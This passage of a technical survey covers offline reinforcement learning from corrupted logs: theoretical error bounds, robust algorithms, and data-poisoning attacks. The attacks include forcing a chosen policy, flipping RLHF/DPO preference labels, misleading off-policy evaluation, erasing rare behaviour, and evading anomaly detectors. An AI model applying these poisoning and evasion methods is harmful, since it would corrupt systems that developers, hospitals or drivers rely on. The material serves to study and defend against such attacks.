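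For long episodes, ε must be far below ξ for the bound to be useful. When σ is small, the second term is about H³ε/ξ. The largest possible loss is H, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about ξ/H². With ξ at 1% and 500 steps, that is one record in 25 million. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) removes one factor of H, which raises the limit to about one record in 50,000. The lower bound of dHε is smaller by another factor of H, so these figures may reflect the limits of the proofs more than those of learning.

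An adversary can also damage coverage by erasing the records of a rare situation, so the log the learner receives may have poor coverage even if the original had good coverage. Nika and colleagues study this for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When the corrupted log still has uniform coverage, the part of their bound due to corruption is of order H²dε. When only the original log is known to have the minimum coverage they require, this part rises to H²d^(3/2)√ε, or to H²d³ε under an extra assumption about the features. Without the H² factor, these three terms are 0.001, 0.32 and 0.1 when d = 10 and ε = 0.01%.

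Learning to play a game also requires broader logs, which must show what happens when either player departs from good play. Otherwise, the learner can't tell whether an opponent could exploit its strategy. The lower bound of order dHε still applies, and it is still impossible to adapt to an unknown ε without full coverage.

The ratio ε/ξ also appears when people compare behaviours instead of recording numerical rewards. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the bound on the error in the estimated reward weights is ε/ξ multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with H. When H is ten steps, that factor is more than 22,000. This is an upper bound, so the true error may be much smaller.

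### Grouping records by source

If each record is labeled with its source, the adversary can't concentrate the attack in the same way. If two of the 20 cars are hostile, they supply only two of the 20 averages for any action that all the cars recorded, however rare that action is in the log.

Chen and colleagues' method calculates a range of plausible values from each car's data, finds the largest group of cars whose ranges all overlap, and averages their results. A hostile car can join the group only if its range overlaps with those of the honest cars in it.

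The method uses its estimate for an action in a given state and step only if more than 2αm of the m contributors have data on it, where α is the hostile share. With 20 cars and α = 10%, at least five cars must have data. If only four did, two might be honest and two hostile, and the learner couldn't tell which pair was honest. When too few cars have data, the method sets the estimate to zero and applies the largest possible penalty for uncertainty. As with the median method, the learner misses what only three honest cars recorded, however many records each supplied.

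Poor coverage matters only for situations that arise under the comparison policy. The bound adds 2H times the expected number of steps per episode that fall in poorly covered situations under that policy. If one drive in 1,000 contains one such step and H is 500, this adds 1 unit of reward to the bound. A situation counts as well covered only if more than 2αm honest contributors have data on it, because hostile contributors can withhold theirs.

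The rest of the bound shrinks to zero as the honest contributors supply more data, as long as coverage is reasonably even and α is below one third. Therefore, the lasting error that Zhang and colleagues found disappears for well-covered situations. The method still takes α as an input, so whoever runs it has to decide how many contributors might be hostile.

If each contributor supplies only a limited amount of data, some error remains even with infinitely many contributors. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies how well a learner can estimate the probabilities of outcomes, such as the possible next states after an action. When each contributor supplies k samples and a fraction α of contributors are corrupted, no method can reliably get the total error in the probabilities below α/√(2k). At α = 10%, this limit is 0.007 for 100 samples per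 contributor and 0.0007 for 10,000.

The square root arises because a small difference between two sets of probabilities is about √k times easier to detect in a batch of k samples than in a single sample. An adversary who controls a share α of the batches can hide a difference of only about α between whole batches, or about α/√k in the underlying probabilities. As with other robust estimates, no useful estimate is possible once α reaches one half.

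Qiao and Valiant also allow honest sources to differ from the target distribution by up to η, which adds 2η to the minimum error no matter how much data each source supplies. For the cars, the relevant differences are in the rewards and next states that follow the same action, perhaps because the cars have different brakes or sensors. Differences in driving style matter less, because the method of Chen and colleagues allows each honest contributor to choose states and actions with different frequencies.

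One of Qiao and Valiant's algorithms reaches the optimal error but takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes, and its proof requires α below 1/900. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) introduced an algorithm efficient enough for the first experiments on the problem. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) sets a target larger by a factor of √log(1/α), or about 1.5 at α = 10%.

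Capping the largest batches wastes some honest data, but Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. The smallest possible error depends on the total size of the smallest (1 − 2α)m honest batches, which in the example come from 16 of the 18 honest cars. Even if the other two honest cars had unlimited data, the two hostile cars could report just as much, and the learner couldn't tell which pair was honest.

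### When only a few features matter

The lower bound of dHε assumes that all d features might matter. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* that only s features affect the rewards and next states, though the learner doesn't know which. For example, a driving system might record 10,000 features of each situation, only ten of which determine what happens next. The adversary can corrupt entire trajectories, up to a share ε of them.

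This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a table can't be sparse in this sense. Each state-action pair in a table has its own feature, and that feature must be relevant because every action leads to some next state. In a sparse problem, many situations share the few relevant features, so a record of one situation is also evidence about others.

If the log covers only the best policy well, the part of the loss due to corruption is at most of order H³√(sκε), where κ measures how much more often that policy visits some situations than the log does. The bound for earlier methods has d in place of s. With 10,000 features (d), ten of them relevant (s), the sparse bound is about 32 times smaller. Unlike the earlier bounds, it can also be useful when the log has fewer trajectories than features.

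The advantage is less clear under full coverage, where Tran and colleagues give a bound of order H³s√ε/ξ, compared with H³√d·ε/ξ for earlier methods on the same scale. With the same numbers of features and 1% contamination, s√ε and √d·ε both equal 1. At 0.01%, s√ε is 0.1 and √d·ε is 0.01, so the older bound has the smaller corruption term, although it requires a much larger log. Tran and colleagues suspect that a better regression method could improve their result.

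Sparsity also affects which kind of pessimism works. The standard approach lowers the estimated value of each state-action pair separately. When the relevant features are unknown, the penalty for each pair has to cover the worst possible set of features, and this set can differ from one pair to the next. The penalties can then become so large that the guarantee is useless, even with clean data. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. This method fixes the policy before evaluating it, so it only has to avoid overestimating that policy's total return from the starting state.

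No one yet knows how to run this method efficiently when coverage is partial. The regression step behind the √ε bound searches for the best subset of features, which is computationally intractable in general. A faster regression method changes the dependence on contamination from √ε to ε^(1/4). At 1% contamination, that raises the term from 0.1 to 0.32. Even then, the evaluation step must find a solution using at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time way to do this without further assumptions about the data.

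## Offline reinforcement learning algorithms built to resist corruption

The full-coverage guarantee of Zhang and colleagues applies to an algorithm called robust least-squares value iteration. The algorithm makes only one change to ordinary value iteration when coverage is full, and two when coverage is partial.

### Robust value iteration

The algorithm splits the log at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode, and estimates values backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the values as a weighted sum of the d features, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and limits the result to the range of returns still possible.

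Ordinary value iteration fits its weights by least squares, which a few extreme values can ruin. The robust version can use any regression method that meets two conditions when data are plentiful. If the log covers every direction of the feature space, the error in the fitted weights must be of order ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage in the least-covered direction. If it doesn't, the squared prediction error, averaged over the log, must be of order ε. The partial-coverage guarantee contains a square root because a squared error of ε allows a typical error of √ε.

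With full coverage, the penalty is zero and the loss due to corruption is proportional to ε/ξ. In the best case, ξ is about 1/d and this loss is of order H³dε, which exceeds the lower bound only by factors of H.

With partial coverage, the penalty must account for how much an adversary could have shifted each estimate. In the tabular setting, it is roughly H√(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the log. In the earlier example, the rare action makes up 2% of the log and has an average reward of 0.75, while the common action has an average reward of 0.50. At ε = 1%, the penalties are about 0.71 for the rare action and 0.10 for the common one. Subtracting them reduces the estimates to 0.04 and 0.40, so the learner chooses the common action.

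A penalty of Hε/ν would be tighter in this example and would lead to the same choice. Zhang and colleagues avoided its general form because it becomes very loose when features overlap and coverage is poor. In their simulation with three features, a million records and 1% contamination, the tighter penalty stayed close to the worst possible damage while coverage was good, but rose far above it as one direction became rare. The √ε penalty was looser at first but remained bounded.

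The resulting loss is at most of order H²d√(κε), where κ measures how much more often the comparison policy visits some situations than the log does. The lower bound is of order dHε. The gap between √ε and ε is a factor of ten at 1% contamination and a hundred at 0.01%, and Zhang and colleagues expect that closing this gap will require a new penalty. Even when κ is 1, the guarantee is better than the largest possible loss, H, only if ε is below about 1/(Hd)². With ten features, that is 0.01% for ten-step episodes and one record in 25 million for 500-step episodes. The penalty also requires an upper limit on ε. Under partial coverage, every method needs such a limit.

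### Giving isolated records less weight

Ye and colleagues keep least squares but give less weight to records in directions the data covers poorly. Suppose a learner models reward as a straight line in speed, and nearly all its records lie between 40 and 60 km/h, with one at 150. A false reward at 150 tilts the line, while the same false reward at 50 hardly moves it. Their method, uncertainty weighting, divides each record's squared error by a number that grows with the record's uncertainty. In linear problems, this uncertainty is roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of records that bear on the same direction.

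The weights and the uncertainties depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until none changes by more than a factor of two. Ye and colleagues prove that this process ends and that the approximate weights are accurate enough for their guarantee to hold.

The weights depend only on the recorded states and actions, so they limit the influence of true and false rewards alike. In a table, where state-action pairs share no features, all the records of one pair get the same weight, so their average doesn't change. The protection in this case comes from the pessimism penalty, which rises because the records count for less.

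For linear problems with d features, corruption adds a loss of order dζ/n, where ζ is the sum of the sizes of the errors and n is the number of episodes. This matches the lower bound. Ye and colleagues contrast it with robust value iteration, where the term is of order d√(ζ/n). With ten features, 1,000 episodes and a ζ of 1, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.32, on a scale where an episode returns at most 1.

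That comparison overstates the newer method's advantage, because the two results require different coverage. The dζ/n bound assumes that the log covers every direction about equally well, and under full coverage the loss of robust value iteration also grows in proportion to the corruption. If the log covers only the best policy well, Ye and colleagues' bound includes a coefficient that itself depends on the weights, so it is not clear that the bound closes the √ε gap.

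The theory also assumes that the learner knows ζ, but a default setting works without this knowledge if ζ is at most about √n. For 10,000 episodes, that limit is a total error equal to the full return of 100 episodes. Ye and colleagues instead tuned the setting in their experiments.

The neural-network version trains ten Q-functions and gives less weight to records on which they disagree. Across three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption to rewards or next states, it earned an average return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same algorithm with all records weighted equally. About two thirds of that gain came from one robot, HalfCheetah, whose returns are on a larger scale. On Hopper, the average return rose by 29%.

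### Copying the better actions

Much of the later work with neural networks builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021. IQL fits Q(s, a) to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the recorded next state. It then fits V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. The experiments below weight the squared error by 0.7 when V is too low and 0.3 when it is too high, which pulls V towards the Q-values of the better recorded actions. Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each record by exp(βA), where A = Q − V is the action's advantage. With β at 3, advantages of −1, 0 and +1 give weights of 0.05, 1 and 20.

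None of these steps needs a value for an action missing from the log. The weights can reduce or increase an outlier's effect. In the earlier example of a gentle bend, one record at full lock among 100 made plain cloning steer 6.5° instead of 2°. IQL steers 2.2° if the outlier has an advantage of −1 and the other records 0, but about 78° if false rewards give the outlier an advantage of +1.

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness mainly to the cloning step. They kept its value functions but trained the policy to maximize the Q-value rather than to copy recorded actions. With 10% of each element of the log corrupted, the modified version's score fell almost to zero, well below that of plain cloning.

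They also prove that corruption costs IQL at most

(2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N),

apart from ordinary errors of imitation. Here R is the largest possible reward, M measures coverage, N is the number of records, and ζ is their version of the corruption total. The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count only γ^t as much as an immediate one. At the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, no return can exceed 100R, so the bound is informative only if Mζ/N is below 1/40,000. The experiments corrupted 30% of the records, far beyond what the theorem can explain.

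The theorem is also of limited use because it compares the policy with what IQL would have learned from clean data, which may be far from the best policy. It also assumes that IQL has already found the correct value function, although false next states do much of their damage by corrupting that function.

### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues' improved version, Robust IQL, makes three changes. The first is to normalise the observations by subtracting each measurement's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean logs, but it helped on most of the corrupted logs Yang and colleagues tested.

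The largest improvement came from replacing the squared error in the Q-function's fit with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The value of a false next state can be far from the correct one, so corrupted next states produce heavy-tailed training targets, in which extreme values are common. Under the Huber loss, an extreme target affects the fit no more than a moderately wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the right Q-values from enough data, even if the errors have infinite variance. The proof requires the errors to average zero, which an adversary has no reason to ensure.

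The last change is to how Robust IQL handles disagreement between Q-functions. Standard IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate, which penalises corrupted records because the two tend to disagree more on them. But when next states are false, repeatedly taking the minimum can push the estimates further and further below zero. Robust IQL instead trains three or five Q-functions and takes a low quantile. If five estimates are 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the minimum is 2 but the 25% quantile is 6, so one very low estimate no longer decides the result. This rule penalises suspicious records in the log, whereas ordinary pessimism penalises actions missing from it. Rare genuine records could also cause disagreement and lose influence.

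The main tests used logs from three simulated robots, with one element corrupted in 30% of the records. Random corruption shifted each measurement by up to one standard deviation, or replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption used a trained agent's value function to choose damaging changes within one standard deviation, or reversed the sign of the reward. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Averaged over the three robots, the scores were:

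| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

The gain was by far the largest for next states, as the Huber loss would suggest. Random errors in observations remained the hardest case.

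Doubling the size of the adversarial changes to actions, without corrupting any more records, cut Robust IQL's score from 66.1 to 7.9 on the Walker2d robot and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. A tolerance of 30% contamination therefore depends on the size of the errors.

The results also depend on tuning. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of three settings and list separate choices for each robot and each kind of corruption. They don't explain how they chose, but they scored every agent in the clean simulator. Someone with only a corrupted log has no such scores and may not know which element was corrupted. However, one combination performed at or near the best level when they corrupted all four elements at once, so a reasonable default may exist.

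### Later variants

A policy that uses several past steps can compensate for one bad observation. Yang and colleagues compared Robust IQL with the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the steps before it. Under random errors in observations, the Decision Transformer averaged 51.1 and Robust IQL averaged 39.4. Across all four kinds of random corruption, however, the Decision Transformer had the lower average, 46.0 against 60.0, and it took about three times as long to train. The Robust Decision Transformer of 2024 adapts this design to corrupted logs.

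Other successors to Robust IQL try to identify or repair the bad records. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) point out that methods based on uncertainty or inconsistency assume corrupted data will show these signs, which isn't always true. They also describe ADG, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean log before training but requires extra computation.

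Xu and Chen leave the log unchanged and change how the network learns from it. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters greatly increases the error, so they use sharpness-aware minimisation to look for flatter ones. Each update moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the correction needed there, and applies that correction to the original parameters. They use the method only for V, because using it only for the policy or only for Q made their test results worse.

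They corrupted 30% of the records, either in the observations alone or separately in the observations, actions and rewards. The average scores over three robots, with three training runs each, were:

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL with sharpness-aware training | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Robust IQL with sharpness-aware training | 39.5 | 40.1 |

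IQL improved in all 12 settings, but Robust IQL got worse in four of its 12, so the improvement was not as consistent as Xu and Chen say. Much of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption also comes from a single setting, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28. Xu and Chen chose the distance of the short move separately for each algorithm, robot and type of attack, with values from 0.1 to 1.0.

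Without the new training method, Robust IQL did no better than IQL under random corruption. Neither of these tests included corrupted next states, where Robust IQL had its greatest advantage.

In *CAWR*, Hu (2025) uses "corruption" in a milder sense, to mean poor actions in ordinary benchmark logs with no added errors. Hu shows that IQL's squared error lets these actions pull the policy away from the good ones, by an amount that grows with their share, weight and distance. Hu proposes combining a policy loss that flattens for distant actions with more frequent sampling of records that have a high estimated advantage.

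On one Hopper log, the flattest loss raised the score from 59 to 76. Adding the sampling gave scores from 30 to 96, depending on the sampling rule. Hu reports the highest score reached during training, which favours unstable methods and again requires a clean simulator. The sampling could also do harm in a log with false rewards, because IQL already gives large weights to records with inflated advantages, and this method would also select them more often.

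*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) trains a policy on a corrupted log and then improves it with new experience that may also be corrupted. The paper describes its method, RPEX, as the first designed for corruption in both phases.

### When the log holds comparisons

Rewards are often hard to write down, so some logs record which of two trajectories a person preferred. This is the usual form of data in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, says that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 0 with probability

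1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀))),

where r₁ and r₀ are their total rewards. If the totals differ by 2, the better trajectory wins about 88% of the time. The learner infers the reward function from the comparisons, and false preferences can distort it everywhere.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an adversary alter a share ε of the comparisons, including the trajectories themselves. Their method fits the reward function to the 1 − ε share of comparisons that it explains best, much like trimming demonstrations. When the data have full coverage, it passes this reward function to a robust offline algorithm such as robust value iteration. Otherwise, it forms a set of plausible reward functions and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

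With full coverage, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2L), where L bounds the norm of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H for a trajectory of H steps. For 100 steps, that factor can reach about 485 million.

With partial coverage, the loss grows as ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% contamination. The exponent is so small because robust value iteration returns only a policy and its estimated value. The method must therefore rerun it with many slightly different reward functions to estimate how the value changes with the reward. With ten steps, ten features and 1% contamination, the theorem uses about three trillion runs, ignoring constants. To avoid this, Mandal and colleagues designed an offline algorithm that also returns the average features its policy encounters, so the method can calculate the change directly. This improves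 the rate to √ε, though under a different condition on coverage.

A more practical approach gives each comparison its own correction. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) add an unknown number δᵢ to the reward difference in comparison i and penalize it by λ|δᵢ|. If λ is large enough, most corrections stay at zero. A label that contradicts the fitted reward gets a positive correction, so it changes the reward function less.

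The correction has a simple formula, so the method, R³M, adds little computation. In ordinary training, each comparison's effect on the reward function is weighted by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded preference. R³M caps this weight at λ. If λ is 0.3, labels with probabilities of 1% and 50% both get a weight of 0.3, instead of 0.99 and 0.5. As with the Huber loss, once a label reaches the cap, making it less probable doesn't increase its influence.

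For single-step decisions with S states and A actions, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is of order (s + SA)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons and n is the total. Corruption doesn't change the rate of learning as long as s is no larger than SA. With 1,000 state-action pairs, the limit is about 1,000 corrupted comparisons, which is 1% of 100,000 comparisons but 0.1% of a million. If the corrupted share stays fixed as the log grows, some error always remains.

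Their language-model experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed log of comparisons without a separate reward function. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on public preference data, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. When no labels were deliberately altered, adding the corrections raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each test used 800 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

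The method gave positive corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude 3's preferences matched those labels less often than the rest, which suggests that some were mistakes, though people can also disagree about which summary is better. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped additional labels at random, DPO with the corrections still did better than plain DPO. Random flips don't test the method against an adversary who reverses every comparison on one topic. Those false labels would be consistent with one another, and the method could correct the honest labels instead.

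## Poisoning that makes a policy fail or follow the attacker's plan

An adversary who reverses every comparison on one topic has chosen which records to change and how. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change to a log's rewards that will make the learner adopt the attacker's chosen policy. The learner then follows that policy without the cue that a backdoor needs.

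### Forcing a chosen policy

One of the two learners that Ma and colleagues study keeps a table of the estimated average reward and next-state probabilities for each state-action pair, then finds the best policy for this estimated world. The attacker knows the whole log and the learner's method, but may alter only the rewards. Ma and colleagues prove that, for any policy the attacker chooses, some change to the rewards will make the learner adopt it. Because the problem is convex, the attacker can find the smallest such change exactly.

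How much an attacker must change the rewards depends on how bad the chosen policy looks in the clean log. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the policy's action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus a small margin. The largest change to any one reward must be at least ½(1 − γ)Δ and never needs to exceed ½(1 + γ)Δ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and Δ at 1, these limits are 0.05 and 0.95.

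The total change also depends on the size of the log, because the learner averages the rewards for each pair. If every pair has 5,000 records, the changes must add up to at least 250. The attacker can spread the change for a pair over all its records or put it all into one, since a single record can shift a mean by any amount. Using one record means altering fewer records, but a reward that is wrong by thousands of times the usual amount is easy to spot.

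The experiments used small logs. In one grid world, where the log had one record for each state-action pair, changing a single reward made the agent cross two cells where it loses 10 points each. The changed reward was for an action in the final cell, where the agent stays and can collect that reward again at every later step. In a second grid world, the attack required changing 12 of 124 rewards.

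The other learner controlled a simulated vehicle using a linear model of its motion. Changing 10 of 400 rewards (2.5%) made the vehicle stop near a point the attacker chose. The changes had a total size of 5.4, compared with 2,089 for the original rewards. By contrast, the random reward errors in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* did much harm only when they were large.

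The number of poisoned records needed to force a policy through preference data seems to grow in proportion to the log. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing log, knows the environment fully, and can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. Even this attacker must add pairs in proportion to the size of the original log, according to the summary in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

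The 2026 paper considers an attacker who can only flip existing labels. For direct preference optimisation with a simple class of policies, each flip shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. The flips must together cancel the clean loss's gradient at the attacker's chosen policy. If that gradient has length 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the log with the same mix of comparisons roughly doubles both the gradient and the minimum number of flips. The attacker cannot produce some policies, however many labels they flip.

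### Misleading the people who choose a policy

An attacker can also leave the policy alone and corrupt the log that people use to judge it. Off-policy evaluation uses records of someone else's behaviour to estimate how well a policy would perform. Hospitals, for example, may need this method because they can't simply test a treatment policy on patients. A wrong estimate may lead them to adopt a bad policy or reject a good one.

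Many estimators reweight the log. Suppose the policy being evaluated always brakes in some state, and the logged drivers braked there 95% of the time. The estimator then multiplies the later rewards by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The evaluator usually has to estimate this probability from the log. If corrupted records push the estimate down to 1%, the multiplier becomes 100, and two such steps in a drive multiply the rewards that follow them by 10,000.

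Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested five estimators on two simulated medical problems and three control tasks. Their attacker knows the log, the policy under evaluation and the evaluator's method. It estimates each record's influence on the result and alters the recorded states of the most influential ones. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the attacker altered 5% of the records by up to half the typical distance between two logged states, which is a substantial change. The errors in the estimated value were:

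| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation (fits a value function) | 334% |
| Weighted doubly robust (combines a value function with reweighting) | 118% |
| Per-decision importance sampling (reweights each reward) | 1.6% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.2% |
| Weighted importance sampling | under 0.01% |

The last two estimators divide by the sum of the weights, which limits the influence of any one trajectory. Weighted importance sampling averages the logged returns, so its estimate can't leave their range, but it can still be badly wrong within it. On a task where a car must climb a hill, the attack caused an error of 100% in this estimator and between 47% and 99% in the consistent weighted one. The paper is unclear about how much data the attack corrupted in that test. The introduction mentions 3–5% of the states, while the results caption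 gives a share of "1.0".

Random changes of the same size caused no significant error. Well-chosen changes to randomly selected records did almost as much damage as the full attack in the two medical simulations, probably because the records there had similar influence.

Lobo and colleagues also tried two standard anomaly detectors on the poisoned logs. Local outlier factor found at most 8% of the altered records when the attack targeted the doubly robust estimator. Isolation forests found all of them in the cancer simulation, but also flagged 26% of the genuine records. Lobo and colleagues count this as a failure. An evaluator willing to discard about a quarter of the genuine data could still use isolation forests to remove the poisoned records, but might also discard the records of unusual patients.

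### Erasing rare behaviour

Other attacks are meant only to make the policy fail. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes one that alters rare behaviour patterns so that they resemble common ones. In a driving log, the attacker might make the few records of sharp turns look more like driving straight. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs, finds the short sequences of groups that occur least often, and changes those records by no more than 5% of their original size.

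The argument for this attack is that poor coverage compounds over a sequence. If a policy is twice as likely as the logged drivers to take the right action at each of five steps, it produces the whole sequence 32 times as often. Zhou and colleagues' upper limit on the error in estimated values can grow by this factor, though the actual error may be much smaller.

In one study, an attacker poisoned 1% of the records in logs from three simulated robots and a driving simulator. The policies were trained by behaviour cloning and three offline methods: conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and BCQ and BEAR, which keep the policy's actions close to those in the log. When the attacker grouped the raw data, performance fell by 83% on average and by 67% to 91% in individual results. When the attacker grouped features learned by an agent trained on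 the clean log, performance fell by 90% on average and by at most 94%. Poisoning 5% of the records increased the average losses only to 89% and 93%.

With 5% of the records poisoned, an anomaly detector called GradCon did little better than chance. Only 7.8% of the records it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected from random flagging. Zhou and colleagues tried no other detector. They also report that their choice of sequences did more damage than a random choice.

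The results for behaviour cloning are hard to explain. A clone that copied every altered record exactly would still act almost as the original demonstrator did, and cloning does not use value estimates, which poor coverage could distort. Small errors can compound when a robot is close to falling, but the average loss for cloning was 82%, nearly as large as for the other methods. Zhou and colleagues used only one random seed for each environment, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

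### Spending more on influential records

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of change among the records. They measure a record's influence by its temporal-difference error, the gap between its estimated value and the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. If the sum of the squared changes is capped, the best division makes each change proportional to the record's error.

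Suppose three records have errors of 1, 2 and 10, and the squares of the changes can add up to at most 105. Changes of 1, 2 and 10, proportional to the errors, use the whole budget, and multiplying each change by its error gives a total of 105. Three equal changes of about 5.9 use the same budget but give a total of only 77. If applied strictly, the proportional rule alters every record whose error isn't zero, so the contamination share is a poor measure of such an attack.

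Qiu and colleagues tested CQL, BCQ, BEAR and IQL on the Walker2d robot, with five seeds and seven combinations of share and size. These apparently ranged from changes of 0.5 to 1% of the records to changes of 0.05 to 10% of them. The average losses over all 28 tests were:

| Attack | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Random changes to random records | 4.5% |
| Harmful changes to random records | 18.0% |
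| Harmful changes of a fixed size to records with large errors | 40.7% |
| Harmful changes in proportion to each record's error | 49.3% |

Most of the damage therefore came from changing records in a harmful direction and choosing influential ones, while dividing the budget well added less. The proportional attack caused losses of 14% to 85%. IQL lost 25% on average, less than half as much as any other algorithm. In three of the seven IQL tests, harmful changes to random records did more damage than fixed-size changes to records with large errors, so a large error doesn't always mean that a record is influential.

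The abstract says the attack evades statistical and spectral detectors, but the paper reports no tests against such detectors. It also gives no results for the other two robots it names.

The figures from Zhou and colleagues also look surprisingly high next to these. The proportional attack reduced CQL's return on Walker2d by 28%, apparently in the 10% setting. Zhou and colleagues report an 86% reduction for the same algorithm and robot after changing a tenth as many records. The attacks differ in design and the two papers may scale their changes differently, but nobody has compared the attacks directly.

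### Random and targeted corruption at the same share

Planning the errors helps an attacker much more against some learning methods than others. In the 2023 tests by Yang and colleagues, with 30% of the records corrupted, switching from random to planned errors raised the average loss from 42% to 67% for CQL, from 31% to 46% for IQL, and from 0.4% to 13% for behaviour cloning. Two methods that use many value functions had already lost 62% and 69% with random errors, and planned errors raised this only to 70% and 71%.

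Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and next states, so only corrupted observations or actions can affect it. Harmful changes did more damage than random ones only when they were made to actions, where its average score was about 26 with random errors and 12 with harmful ones.

Comparing the random and planned attacks at an equal share of corrupted records is less fair for rewards, because the planned attack only reversed the rewards' sign, while the random errors could be far larger. One method scored 4 on Walker2d after the random attack and 57 after the planned one.

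The gap between planned and random corruption was smaller in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which tested agents that choose actions by predicting what will happen next. The prediction model had trained on a million clean records, and the attacker then altered the next states in 10% of the 5,000 records used to update it. Over 12 simulated tasks, with ten seeds each, the planned attack reduced the return by an average of 13%, and random changes reduced it by 7%. The largest loss from the planned attack was 25%. Random changes did more harm than the planned attack in two tasks, pushing an object and stacking cubes.

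These losses come from settings that favour concealment, which limit the attacker to errors about as large as the model's own. In the pushing task, a detector that adds up prediction errors along a trajectory performed at chance against this version of the attack. Against a more aggressive version, it scored 0.86 at distinguishing poisoned from clean trajectories, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a walking task, removing the worst-fitting 20% of the records made the attack more damaging. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned records fitted well enough to stay, while genuine ones were removed.

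The gap exists partly because an attacker can choose influential records and push them all the same way. Random errors mostly land on records with little influence, and errors in different directions partly cancel. An attacker who must keep every change small loses much of this advantage.

The amount of corruption needed also depends on how well the log covers the targeted behaviour. Randomly corrupting 1% of a log affects only about 1% of the records of a rare manoeuvre, but an attacker can corrupt all of them, as in the theoretical attack on the least-covered state-action pair. The damage to overall performance depends on how often the policy needs that manoeuvre and whether it can recover without it.

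### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attackers know more than a real contributor would. The attackers studied by Ma and colleagues and by Lobo and colleagues have the full log and know exactly how the victim will use it. Qiu and colleagues' budget rule requires value estimates close to the learner's. In their main tests, Hu and colleagues give the attacker the model's weights and training loss, and a clean copy of the environment. They also report a preliminary attack that worked without the victim's exact weights. Public datasets and openly released models can provide some of this information, and some attacks on pessimistic learners need much less information.

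The raw-data version of the attack by Zhou and colleagues doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm, but the attacker still has to know which patterns are rare. They tested CQL on Walker2d with an attacker who could access only 1% of the log, in consecutive steps. The loss was 70%, compared with 86% when the attacker could access the whole log.

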